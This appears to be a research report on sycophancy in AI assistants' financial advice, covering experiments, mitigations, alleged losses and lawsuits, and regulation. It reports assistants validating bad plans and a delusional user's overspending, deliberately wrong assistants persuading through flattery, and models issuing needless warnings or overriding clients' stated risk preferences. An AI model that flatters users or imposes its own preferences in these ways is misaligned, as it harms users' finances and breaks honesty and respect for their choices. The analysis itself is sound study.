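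These results all come from GPT-4o, and no replication on a newer model appears to have been published. Newer models may well do better without special instructions, since GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than GPT-5 in Dubois and colleagues' tests on other subjects. The studies measured what people said they believed, not what they did with their money.

### How difficult the arguments should be

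In the third study, the assistant always tried to correct the belief, but it pitched its arguments at, above or below the level at which the person rated their own financial knowledge. Arguments above or below that level were at least three levels away on a seven-level scale. At the lowest level, the assistant couldn't use words such as "stocks", "market" or "investment".

Belief fell by 54 points with matched arguments, 67 with harder ones and 26 with simpler ones. The difference between matched and harder arguments could easily be due to chance. People found the simpler arguments less convincing and thought the assistant was less competent when it used them.

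Talking down to people probably weakens a correction, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Only people who rated themselves average or better could receive arguments three levels below their own, and in the first study people with more financial knowledge changed their minds less. After exclusions, the researchers kept 44% of the matched group and 80% of the group that received simpler arguments, so the matched group may have contained unusually engaged people.

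### Why ordinary assistants can still moderate choices

Differences between the studies may explain why the entrenchment result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that ordinary assistants draw people's choices together. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the assistant was free to argue against the user and people's leanings were new, while Ross and colleagues chose the misconception each person held most strongly. An assistant can also moderate choices on average and still harden some people's views.

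### Telling a model not to be sycophantic

A short instruction not to be sycophantic works much less reliably. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged disputes between the user and someone else. The instruction made GPT-4.1 favour the other person, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B remained heavily biased towards the user. Bhalla and Gligorić found that a similar instruction helped least when users sounded most committed to their view.

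Giving the model ten worked examples was more effective. The examples showed it how to consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. For the cryptocurrency loan, a model would imagine the same question from someone who thought the plan was reckless. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in most models, although Claude Haiku sometimes overcorrected and became biased against the user's view.

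A more detailed instruction can also help. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4 mini to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. On a test of truthfulness, the model answered 81.9% of questions correctly after repeated challenges, compared with 59.6% without the instruction.

### Filtering out the user's views

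Another approach is to remove the user's opinions before the model sees them. After slanted profiles had lowered models' accuracy on the questions about company accounts in *The Price of Agreement*, the researchers tried two repairs. In one, a second model filtered out the slanted material. In the other, they labelled the profile with a reliability score of 0.05 and the relevant documents with 0.95. The share of correct answers changed as follows:

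| Model | No profile | Slanted profile | Profile filtered | Profile labelled unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Filtering recovered about 50% to 70% of the accuracy these models had lost. The label worked better than the filter for Claude but hardly worked for DeepSeek. The researchers also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, on examples containing slanted profiles, but its accuracy when given such a profile rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

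Filtering would be harder for household advice, because the filter would need to remove "bitcoin always recovers" but keep "I'm 58 and have 15,000 in savings". Even with company accounts, it can be unclear what to remove. In one invented profile, the user's team used a simplified formula to calculate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The test counted that formula as a source of error, but a real user might have wanted the assistant to use it.

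### Helping people think it through

An assistant could ask questions that help users find the flaw themselves, without taking sides. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The study compared four groups: people who had no AI, people who could consult an assistant, people who had to consult it, and people who had to consult a version that asked reflective questions and wouldn't give answers. All the versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

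In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a better room became available for free. They couldn't get their money back whichever room they chose, so the amount they had paid shouldn't have affected their choice. Without AI, people who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than people who had paid $30. Among those who had to consult the ordinary assistant, the gap was 16 points. An investor makes the same mistake by keeping a bad fund because they have already put so much into it.

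Another scenario involved a taxi driver who had taken the more reliable of two routes. Without AI, people were 32 points more likely to switch to the worse route if the trip had gone badly than if it had gone well. The ordinary assistant cut this gap to 10 points. The reflective assistant didn't significantly reduce either mistake, which fits Ross and colleagues' finding that thinking about a belief isn't enough to correct it.

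Direct advice also had failures. When choosing a magazine subscription, people who had to consult the ordinary assistant were more easily steered towards an expensive option by a pointless alternative at the same price. The benefit didn't last, either. In a later scenario about a cinema ticket, with no assistant available, people who had consulted one earlier were no better at ignoring money already spent.

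Dropout makes all these results less certain. Of the people without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary assistant and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculates that some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse under worst-case assumptions about the people who left.

### Asking before answering

Human advisers must learn about a client before recommending anything, and asking a question can greatly change an assistant's advice. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models how much of their savings 200 real American households should hold in shares. The profiles included each household's finances and its previous answer to a survey question about risk. The researchers then changed the current answer by one level on a four-level scale.

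When the models answered immediately, this change moved the recommendation by an average of 33.5 percentage points. In another version, a scripted adviser first asked the client about the change. When the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement, the movement fell to 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models followed it slightly more closely than when they answered immediately.

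The clients' replies were scripted and unusually clear, so the result is a best case. The question was also about willingness to take risk, and asking someone to confirm their enthusiasm doesn't challenge a bad plan. The models followed the preference the client confirmed. To challenge the cryptocurrency borrower, an assistant would have to ask about their ability to bear a loss. Ross and Lo leave open whether models give more suitable advice when they gather this kind of information over several turns.

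Assistants that ask about a user's finances may get franker answers than human advisers do. Zaino reports research by So and two colleagues in which people were less willing to tell a financial adviser about frivolous spending than about a medical emergency. They were more open with an AI about embarrassing problems because they didn't expect it to judge them, although they considered human advisers more competent.

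### What users can do themselves

Users can reduce the pressure on an assistant to agree by turning statements into questions. Dubois and colleagues tested this by having a model do the rewording. On their statistical scale, telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered sycophancy by 0.62. Having it reword the statement as a question before answering lowered it by 0.97, and passing the reworded question from one model to another lowered it by 1.68. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a smaller effect than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

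Rewording does not help, though, when a question already assumes the decision. A borrower who asks "Where can I get good rates on a $50,000 loan?" is already asking a question, but needs to ask whether to take the loan at all. The corrective prompts that improved investment portfolios had a similar limit, because users had to know which mistakes to name.

Some users have worked out their own ways to counter validation bias. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user describes asking open questions that don't hint at the preferred answer, and another had set up custom instructions telling the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning. These users had already noticed the problem, but a borrower who is delighted with a validating answer has no reason to change any settings.

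### Training by developers

Developers can reach those users by changing the model itself. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. About 11% concerned personal finance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, but in 18% of those where the user pushed back.

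Anthropic concentrated on relationship advice, where the sycophancy rate was 25%. It identified the ways people typically push back, built artificial conversations around them, and had Claude write two replies to each. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6, and its answers improved in other areas too.

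The wider improvement suggests that training on one subject could make financial advice better. But Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because a lot else changed between the models. The grader checked for things like frankness, proportionate praise and willingness to hold a position, so it could easily miss the omission when a friendly, accurate list of lenders leaves out the risk of the loan.

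Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore good reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested several methods and often found a trade-off between resisting unsupported objections and accepting real evidence. Both seem to involve the same parts of a model's network. A model trained too strongly to resist pressure might keep warning the cryptocurrency borrower even after the borrower discloses $400,000 in savings.

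### Needless warnings and paternalism

Even an accurate assistant could give many needless warnings, because most plans are probably reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their plans, and 100 of those plans are bad. An assistant that objects to 90% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones would give 90 useful warnings and 90 needless ones. If people learn to ignore the warnings, the useful ones won't help them either.

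Some corrections also override choices that belong to the client. Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that answers to the risk question are unreliable. This made the advice steadier, but the models now advised clients who had said they wouldn't take any financial risk to hold 22% in shares, up from 4%. That might be an improvement for clients who had misread the question, but if they had meant their answer, the assistant was substituting its own preference for theirs.

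The misconceptions in Ross and colleagues' studies are general claims that experts reject, so judging them depends little on the user's circumstances. An assistant can correct the claim that bitcoin always recovers without knowing anything about the user, but whether a loan is a mistake depends on the borrower.

### Users who leave

A company that makes its assistant more critical may lose customers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Participants were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

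People in Naveed and Fain's experiments trusted the more accurate version of GPT-5.4 mini less than the ordinary one and rated it less respectful and less satisfying, even though it had been instructed to be respectful. Deliberately sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no benefit from extra flattery. A company may therefore gain little by making today's assistants more sycophantic, but removing their existing sycophancy may make users less satisfied and less trusting.

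An assistant may lose less trust if it presents both sides. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's opinions and 4.56 for one that opposed them. None of these studies involved financial advice, where a user might forgive an unwelcome answer that saves them $16,700 in interest.

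### Persuasion in the wrong direction

Ross and colleagues instruct the model to argue for the opposite of whatever statement they insert, true or false. The same instruction would work just as well for someone who wanted to spread a misconception. A fund company could insert "low fees matter" and supply reasons for buying its expensive funds.

People may not notice when this happens. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with assistants that argued for assigned answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38%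 for the consistently right one. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Feedback on financial advice can take decades, so users have little chance to learn which assistant to distrust.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that an immediate correction more than undid the effect of false arguments. Requiring the model to be truthful also made it less able to promote conspiracies but did not weaken its arguments against them. But a truthful assistant can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, as the validating answer about the loan did.

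### Whether warmth helps people accept correction

A friendly manner might make people more willing to accept a correction. The MIT researchers LaMontagne interviewed suggest that an agreeable tone could help overcome misconceptions. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which a complimentary manner increased trust in an assistant, but warns that people may come to trust the assistant more than it deserves.

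Ross and colleagues provide some support from finance. People who rated the assistant higher on a combined score for being agreeable, convincing and competent changed their beliefs more. But they rated it after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made them like the assistant better. The combined score also doesn't separate warmth from competence.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) looks more directly at people's relationship with a chatbot. When the chatbot corrected its own earlier claim, people who felt a stronger social bond with it changed their beliefs more. The bond made no detectable difference when the correction came from an expert or a web page. This finding is a correlation, and it may not extend to personal financial decisions, because accepting that your own retirement plan is wrong is harder than accepting that a chatbot was wrong.

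Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a belief. Training a model to kindly decline to endorse a bad loan may therefore be harder than writing such a reply. The MIT team is varying the tone and accuracy of answers separately, which should help show whether users can get warm answers without the added errors.

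## What losses have been traced to agreeable financial answers?

Some people have lost savings, jobs or homes after an assistant encouraged them, but most of the cases journalists and lawyers have described happened during a mental health crisis. Losses from ordinary financial plans that an assistant endorsed are much harder to find, and the most quoted survey can't show how common they are.

The person borrowing $50,000 for cryptocurrency could lose money because an assistant wrongly said the loan had no early repayment penalty, because it endorsed the loan and the price then halved, or because it confirmed the borrower's belief that a spirit had promised bitcoin would triple. Endorsing the loan and confirming the delusion are both validation. A factual error like the one about the penalty usually isn't, unless the assistant repeated the user's own mistake, as ChatGPT and Copilot may have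 done with the £25,000 ISA allowance.

### The Pearl survey

In a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 American adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from an AI chatbot. Live Science puts the figure at 27% for Gen Z investors. Its article, by Pawan Jain, also appeared on PBS News as *When managing your money* (2026), so some of the many reports of the figure are the same text.

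Pearl runs an AI platform that also features human experts, so it stands to gain if people decide that a chatbot's answer needs a human check. BenefitsPRO (2025), reporting on another Pearl study, quotes one of those experts, an accountant whom the site presents as its finance expert. Pearl's interest is a reason to look closely at how it got the figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

It isn't clear whom the 19% refers to. Kessel (2025), in *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, applies it to people who took AI advice in the headline but to all Americans in the summary. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI. If both percentages cover all 2,000 adults, about 400 people acted on the advice and 380 of them, or 95%, lost money, which is hard to believe. If the 19% covers only those who acted,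 about 76 people lost money, or just under 4% of adults.

A Pearl spokesperson said that respondents decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and the poll didn't ask how they had lost the money. A tax penalty, a fraud and a bad month on the stock market could all count. Somebody who put $2,000 into an index fund that then fell 6% could report a $120 loss, even though the advice may have been good. Somebody who borrowed money to buy cryptocurrency that then tripled in value would have no loss to report, even though the advice was much worse.

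To detect validation, Pearl would also have needed to know what each person favoured before asking and what the assistant replied. Its figures are more useful as a sign of how people treat the answers. InvestmentNews' *More Americans turning to AI for retirement advice, but experts urge caution* reports that nearly one in three of Pearl's respondents said they rarely double-check AI advice, which would make any kind of error more expensive.

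People also report many problems with other sources. *Financial Experts Urge Caution* (Gibson, 2025) describes a survey in which 57% of Americans regretted financial decisions they had made after trusting online guidance. The CFP Board, which ran the survey, certifies American financial planners and has an interest in people hiring them. Regret is also easier to report than a loss of $100, so the two percentages don't show whether chatbots do better or worse than the rest of the internet.

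### Business plans and legal advice

An office worker in China lost about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,000), according to The Star's *Man loses nearly RM30k following AI-generated advice* (2026). He had saved the money over many years and asked Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, how to invest it. Doubao recommended starting a platform that would give customers access to several AI models, and described the market as open to anyone, with little competition.

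The man spent 10,000 yuan on server equipment and 40,000 on 500 premium accounts with AI services. He planned to find customers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, as Doubao had suggested. Douyin banned his account on the first day, and the business collapsed.

The plan was bad, but this isn't clearly a case of validation, because the man asked an open question and the assistant proposed the business. He may have grown attached to the idea during the conversation and received more encouragement, but The Star doesn't quote the exchange or report a response from Doubao's developer. Some Chinese internet users pointed out that he could have run a small trial first. The assistant should have suggested one when it recommended the business, since buying 10 accounts at the same price would have cost 800 yuan and still revealed the problem with Douyin.

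A dispute over disability benefits looks more like validation, because the user already wanted to reopen her settled claim. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that Graciela Dela Torre settled with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer to reopen the case. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT pushed her to breach the settlement and file dozens of motions that served no legitimate purpose. But the insurer is the one claiming a loss, and it has an interest in describing her motions as pointless.

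A lawsuit against OpenAI by the owner of a bridal design business seems to be mainly about wrong information. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she bought a premium ChatGPT subscription and used it to draft confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. She alleges that the agreements were incomplete or inconsistent and left her intellectual property exposed. The article doesn't put a figure on the damage, and OpenAI could not be reached for comment.

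One episode in her complaint does resemble sycophancy. During a conversation from midnight to 5 a.m., she questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness and asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It supplied what it called a legally binding electronic signature. A sound answer would have told her that a chatbot can't guarantee its accuracy by signing a contract.

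### Losses within a delusion

The most serious allegations come from Hannah Madden, an account manager at a technology company who started using ChatGPT for work in 2024. According to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025), she began asking it about spirituality in June 2025, and it eventually answered in the voice of divine beings. When her money ran short, it allegedly told her, "You're not in deficit. You're in realignment."

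Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Madden's lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT pushed her to quit her job, then encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards. It allegedly promised that divine forces would wipe out the debt. She was placed in psychiatric care against her will and left deep in debt. The summary gives no total.

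If the quotations are accurate and complete, ChatGPT gave Madden a reason to ignore the debt, which is an especially damaging form of validation. The account comes from one side of a lawsuit, though, and short quotations can't show what Madden wrote first or whether ChatGPT also gave warnings. People in a manic episode often spend recklessly without any chatbot, so it's hard to say how much of a debt like this the encouragement caused.

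In *Delusion, paranoia, spiralling* (Longmore, 2025), Joe Alary, a 57-year-old from Toronto, says he lost tens of thousands of dollars during a similar breakdown. He had become convinced that he was helping ChatGPT build an advanced "AI brain". Longmore doesn't explain what he spent the money on or quote ChatGPT's replies.

Adam Thomas worked in the funeral business in Oregon and asked ChatGPT for help with his personal life. Over four months he lost his job, emptied his savings and began living in a van in the desert, according to Futurism's Frank Landymore. Thomas said he had been following an "internal compass", a bodily sensation he took as guidance. He says ChatGPT didn't give him orders but inflated ideas he already had. He has since been trying to sell the van to repay his family.

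Thomas acknowledges other possible causes. Surgery for a tumour when he was 13 left him with lifelong behavioural problems, and he found his job stressful. Neither article gives a figure for his savings. His description of the assistant closely matches validation bias, but the assistant affirmed a belief about a mission, and he lost the money pursuing that mission, not on a particular investment.

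CNN reported on a less severe case, in which a man it called James spent nearly $1,000 on a computer during a delusion and later sought therapy. CNN also joined the online chat of the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by such episodes, but did not independently confirm the other members' stories.

OpenAI has responded to these accounts in general terms. It called cases involving mental health tragic, and said in October 2025 that it had worked with hundreds of mental health experts and cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by up to 80%. That work concerns how the model responds to people in distress, and doesn't show whether it would object to a calm user's plan to max out a credit card.

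### The lawsuits

Several plaintiffs want compensation for losses that include money:

| Plaintiff | Financial harm alleged | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah Madden | Quit her job and fell into debt | Coordinated with similar cases in San Francisco, February 2026 |
| Jacob Irwin | Lost his job and his house | In the same coordinated proceeding |
| John Jacquez | Financial distress | In the same coordinated proceeding |
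| Nippon Life | Harm from a breached settlement and needless motions | Filed in a federal court in Illinois, March 2026 |
| Owner of the bridal business | Harm to the business | Filed in a federal court in California, July 2026 |

The Superior Court's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is dated February 3. Coordination lets one judge handle similar California cases together, but it doesn't establish whether any of the allegations are true.

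Madden claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, failed to warn users and broke California's unfair competition law. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence, according to the National Law Review. None of these claims depends on ChatGPT having given regulated financial advice. In July 2026, the law professor Robin Feldman told the Daily Journal that the core question in such suits was whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. Feldman expects courts to consider how people used the product and whether the warnings were good enough.

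Irwin's suit followed a delusion that put him in hospital for a total of 63 days. Good Morning America reports that his mother gained access to his conversations and asked ChatGPT to assess "what went wrong". It listed several failures, including "over-accommodation of unreality". The list is weak evidence, because a model can't observe why it gave an earlier answer. His mother also asked in a way that assumed something had gone wrong, and an agreeable assistant would probably have listed failures whether or not they were the real cause. The original conversations are much better evidence.

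Jacquez had a mental health condition before the crisis he blames on ChatGPT, according to Futurism. A product can make an existing illness worse, so this doesn't defeat his claim, but a court would have to separate the harm ChatGPT caused from the harm that would have happened anyway.

Madden's and Jacquez's suits both concern GPT-4o, the model whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, so they are limited evidence of how often newer models encourage people in the same way. Another Futurism article describes a more reassuring conversation, in which a Reddit user told ChatGPT they would quit their job to match spare lids with jars that had lost theirs, and ChatGPT told them not to quit. The idea was a joke that had started with the user talking in their sleep, so this was an easy test, and the account comes from a single post.

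### Why the losses are hard to count

News reports and court cases overrepresent conversations that went badly, because people who avoid a loss don't sue and rarely make the news. These sources also miss many losses, because the conversations are private and some people are too embarrassed to talk about what they lost. A borrower may never connect a loan to an agreeable answer about interest rates, and the harm from bad pension advice can take decades to appear.

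Even complete conversation records wouldn't show what people would have done without the assistant. Suppose 1,000 people are thinking about borrowing to buy cryptocurrency, and 300 of them would do it without consulting anyone. If an encouraging assistant raises that to 330 and the price then collapses, 330 people can truthfully report that they lost money after AI encouraged them, even though the assistant caused only 30 of the loans. If it had instead talked 50 people out of borrowing, nobody would have counted the losses they avoided.

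These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise in real studies. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a researcher who read the mostly supportive conversations but had no group who decided alone for comparison could easily have missed that the ordinary assistant moderated people's choices.

None of the losses described here comes from complaint data. Complaints to an ombudsman would be useful if they included the conversation, but in the UK they would probably miss many cases. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 32% of young investors wrongly believed they would get compensation from the ombudsman or the national compensation scheme if AI advice went wrong. Those who know they wouldn't have less reason to complain. Debt charities may be better placed to notice a pattern, because they see people who have borrowed badly for many reasons. An adviser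 there could ask whether the client had consulted an AI assistant before borrowing, and whether they had already decided to borrow when they consulted it.

### What people gain

The gains are just as hard to measure as the losses, and surveys suggest that many people experience both. Fortune (2025) reports an Intuit Credit Karma survey in which 80% of millennials and Gen Z users said AI's financial advice had helped them, while over half said they had made a bad decision because of it. If both figures cover the same users, at least 30% must have reported both, so the survey can't simply be used to count winners and losers.

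In a JD Power survey covered by Michigan Public, more than a third of people who had used AI to manage their finances said the advice helped them make smarter decisions, similar to the share who found their bank's advice helpful. JD Power called the largest group of users "overextended", meaning they might be slightly over budget and have some debt. They asked how to make their money go further and got suggestions such as buying store-brand cereal.

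A household that saves $10 a week by following a tip about cereal has an extra $520 after a year. It could follow the tip without risking its savings, and probably wouldn't have paid a financial planner for it. Sharon Bloodworth, who runs an advisory firm, says AI is wrong more often than it is right, but still sees it as an opportunity to bring financial planning to people without a human adviser.

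For larger decisions, whether users gain from the advice depends on details they may not check. David Kendrick, the IT manager in Ohio, asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise towards his debts or into a Roth IRA, a retirement account in which investments grow tax-free. It suggested the Roth, and he followed the advice. If the interest rate on his debts is 4% a year, he may well come out ahead. If it is 9%, putting $5,000 towards them would have saved him a guaranteed $450 in the first year, and the Roth would have to earn more than that to be worth the risk.

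## Do the rules for financial advisers apply to a chatbot?

The rules for financial advisers mostly don't apply to general-purpose assistants. The British regulator considers them outside its remit, European law probably doesn't cover many of their answers, and no American court appears to have decided whether a company that runs a chatbot is an investment adviser. A bank or broker that offers its own assistant still has its existing duties.

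### The American definition of an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In a 1987 release, SEC staff interpreted this definition broadly, and a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could plausibly meet every part of it.

An assistant that tells a 58-year-old to buy a particular technology fund is giving advice about a security. Advice to borrow $50,000 to buy bitcoin probably doesn't count as advice about a security, although shares in a fund that holds bitcoin are securities. Advising doesn't have to be the company's main business, and giving specific advice on more than rare occasions can be enough. Compensation includes any economic benefit, so a $20 monthly subscription would probably count even though the company charges nothing extra for questions about money.

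The SEC treats robo-advisers, which are automated services that manage portfolios, as investment advisers, so it wouldn't help a robo-adviser to argue that it only supplies software. A chatbot provider could make the same argument, but general-purpose assistants, unlike robo-advisers, usually don't present themselves as advisers.

### The exclusion for publishers

A provider's best defence may be that it resembles a newspaper. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe's firm lost its registration as an adviser after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC tried to stop him.

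The Supreme Court sided with Lowe. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to regulate personal advice, and that Lowe's newsletters gave every subscriber the same commentary regardless of their portfolio. He also hadn't timed them to exploit particular market events.

An assistant's answer to "Which world index funds charge the least?" is much like a newsletter, because most people who ask will get a similar reply. The exclusion is much harder to apply when someone has typed in their age, savings and pension, because the assistant writes that answer for one reader. A stored profile makes the answer even more personal.

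Providers could also argue that the Court was concerned with relationships of trust between people, and a court might decide that nobody has such a relationship with software. They could also invoke the constitutional right to free speech. The majority in *Lowe* avoided the free speech question by interpreting the Act narrowly, but three justices would have decided the case on it. Those justices distinguished publishing from taking personal charge of a client's affairs, and it isn't obvious which of these an assistant does.

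Even if the SEC won such a case, individual users might gain little. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act, though they can cancel the contract and recover what they paid. Someone who lost $60,000 on a fund might get back only the $240 they paid for an annual subscription.

### Consumer protection and the FTC

General consumer law applies to AI companies whether or not they are advisers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

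Deception is easiest to show when a company exaggerates in its advertising. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. A company that advertised a robot financial planner without testing it would run the same risk.

It is less clear that the FTC's rules cover validation bias. The validating answer about the cryptocurrency loan contained no false statement, and the company may never have promised good financial advice. The FTC could argue that the answer was unfair because it left out the main risk, but the company would reply that borrowers can work out for themselves that bitcoin might fall.

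The FTC is now investigating the largest providers. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). OpenAI has promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

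None of the reported demands concerns financial advice, though the request for marketing material could cover it if a company has promoted its assistant for decisions about money. In an earlier investigation of OpenAI, the FTC similarly asked for the company's public claims about accuracy and any research on how well consumers understood its products, according to FKKS's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*.

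### Outside the British perimeter

The FCA calls the boundary of its remit the perimeter. Its March 2026 perimeter report was the first to cover general-purpose assistants, and it named ChatGPT and Claude. The FCA says people who use them for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". It lists the subject among issues outside the perimeter, not among those where it wants the law to change. But it says a model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the perimeter.

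Suppose an authorised adviser wrongly recommends that the 58-year-old give up a secure pension for a technology fund, and the client loses £60,000. The client can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can cover up to £85,000. A client who followed the same recommendation from ChatGPT could use neither. They would have to sue, perhaps under general consumer law, at their own cost and risk. Many users don't know this. Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that 40% of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots.

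Fatchett put requests for specific financial advice to several widely available models, and argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's view deserves serious scrutiny. The wording of the law gives this objection some support. For most authorised firms, investment advice is regulated only if it is a personal recommendation. A wider definition applies to everyone else, including AI companies without authorisation, and an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment can be enough to meet it.

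The British system regulates activities, although the FCA distinguishes assistants by their purpose. In *The Mills Review*, written for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) notes that the rules apply to a regulated activity whether a bank, a technology firm or even a dentist carries it out. The activity must also be carried on "by way of business", and Mills wants the FCA to examine how that test applies to general-purpose tools. However, generic advice, such as a suggestion to hold more shares and fewer bonds, is usually unregulated, and some publications and information services whose main purpose isn't investment advice are excluded.

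Mills recommended a review of the perimeter within three to six months of July 2026. The Treasury had already agreed in April to work with the FCA on how AI affects the boundary (HM Treasury, 2026). Members of the House of Lords then pressed the FCA on whether to bring ChatGPT within its remit (Hughes, 2026).

So far the FCA has preferred warnings to new law. In October, its chief data officer, Rusu, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (*Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026). Three days later, a senior colleague confirmed that the FCA would not advocate legislative change, Professional Adviser reported (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). Disclaimers might correct the false belief about compensation, but they are unlikely to reduce validation bias, since nearly all the answers in Winder and colleagues'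 portfolio study already carried one.

### European advice rules and the AI Act

Under MiFID II, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction in a particular financial instrument. A recommendation is personal if it is presented as suitable for the person or based on their circumstances, and is not issued only to the public. A chatbot's answer such as "Buy this fund, since you won't need the money for ten years" could meet the definition.

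The provider might still be exempt. The directive doesn't cover people who advise on investments in the course of another professional activity and aren't specifically paid for that advice. Lawmakers probably had accountants and lawyers in mind, but a company that charges one subscription for help with everything could try to use the exemption. That argument would be weaker under American law, which doesn't require a separate fee for someone to count as an adviser.

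In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told investment firms that their management remains responsible for decisions made with AI, including when staff use public chatbots. In 2025 it warned investors about relying on public AI tools, whose answers may be inaccurate and whose providers are usually not authorised to give investment advice.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice. The Act's strict rules for these uses therefore cover the model a lender uses to decide on the $50,000 loan, but not the assistant that encouraged the borrower to apply.

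The EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. It also bans manipulative techniques that lead people into seriously harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. That last condition is hard to meet when a chatbot validates a plan the user already favoured. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses.

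### An assistant from a bank or broker

A regulated firm is still bound by its duties when it uses software to talk to customers. If a broker's chatbot recommends a fund, the broker has made the recommendation. Rusu told Reuters that Britain's FCA would apply the Consumer Duty to banks' AI agents, along with the regime that holds named senior managers accountable, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

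A small Canadian case shows how a tribunal might treat a company that blames its chatbot. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

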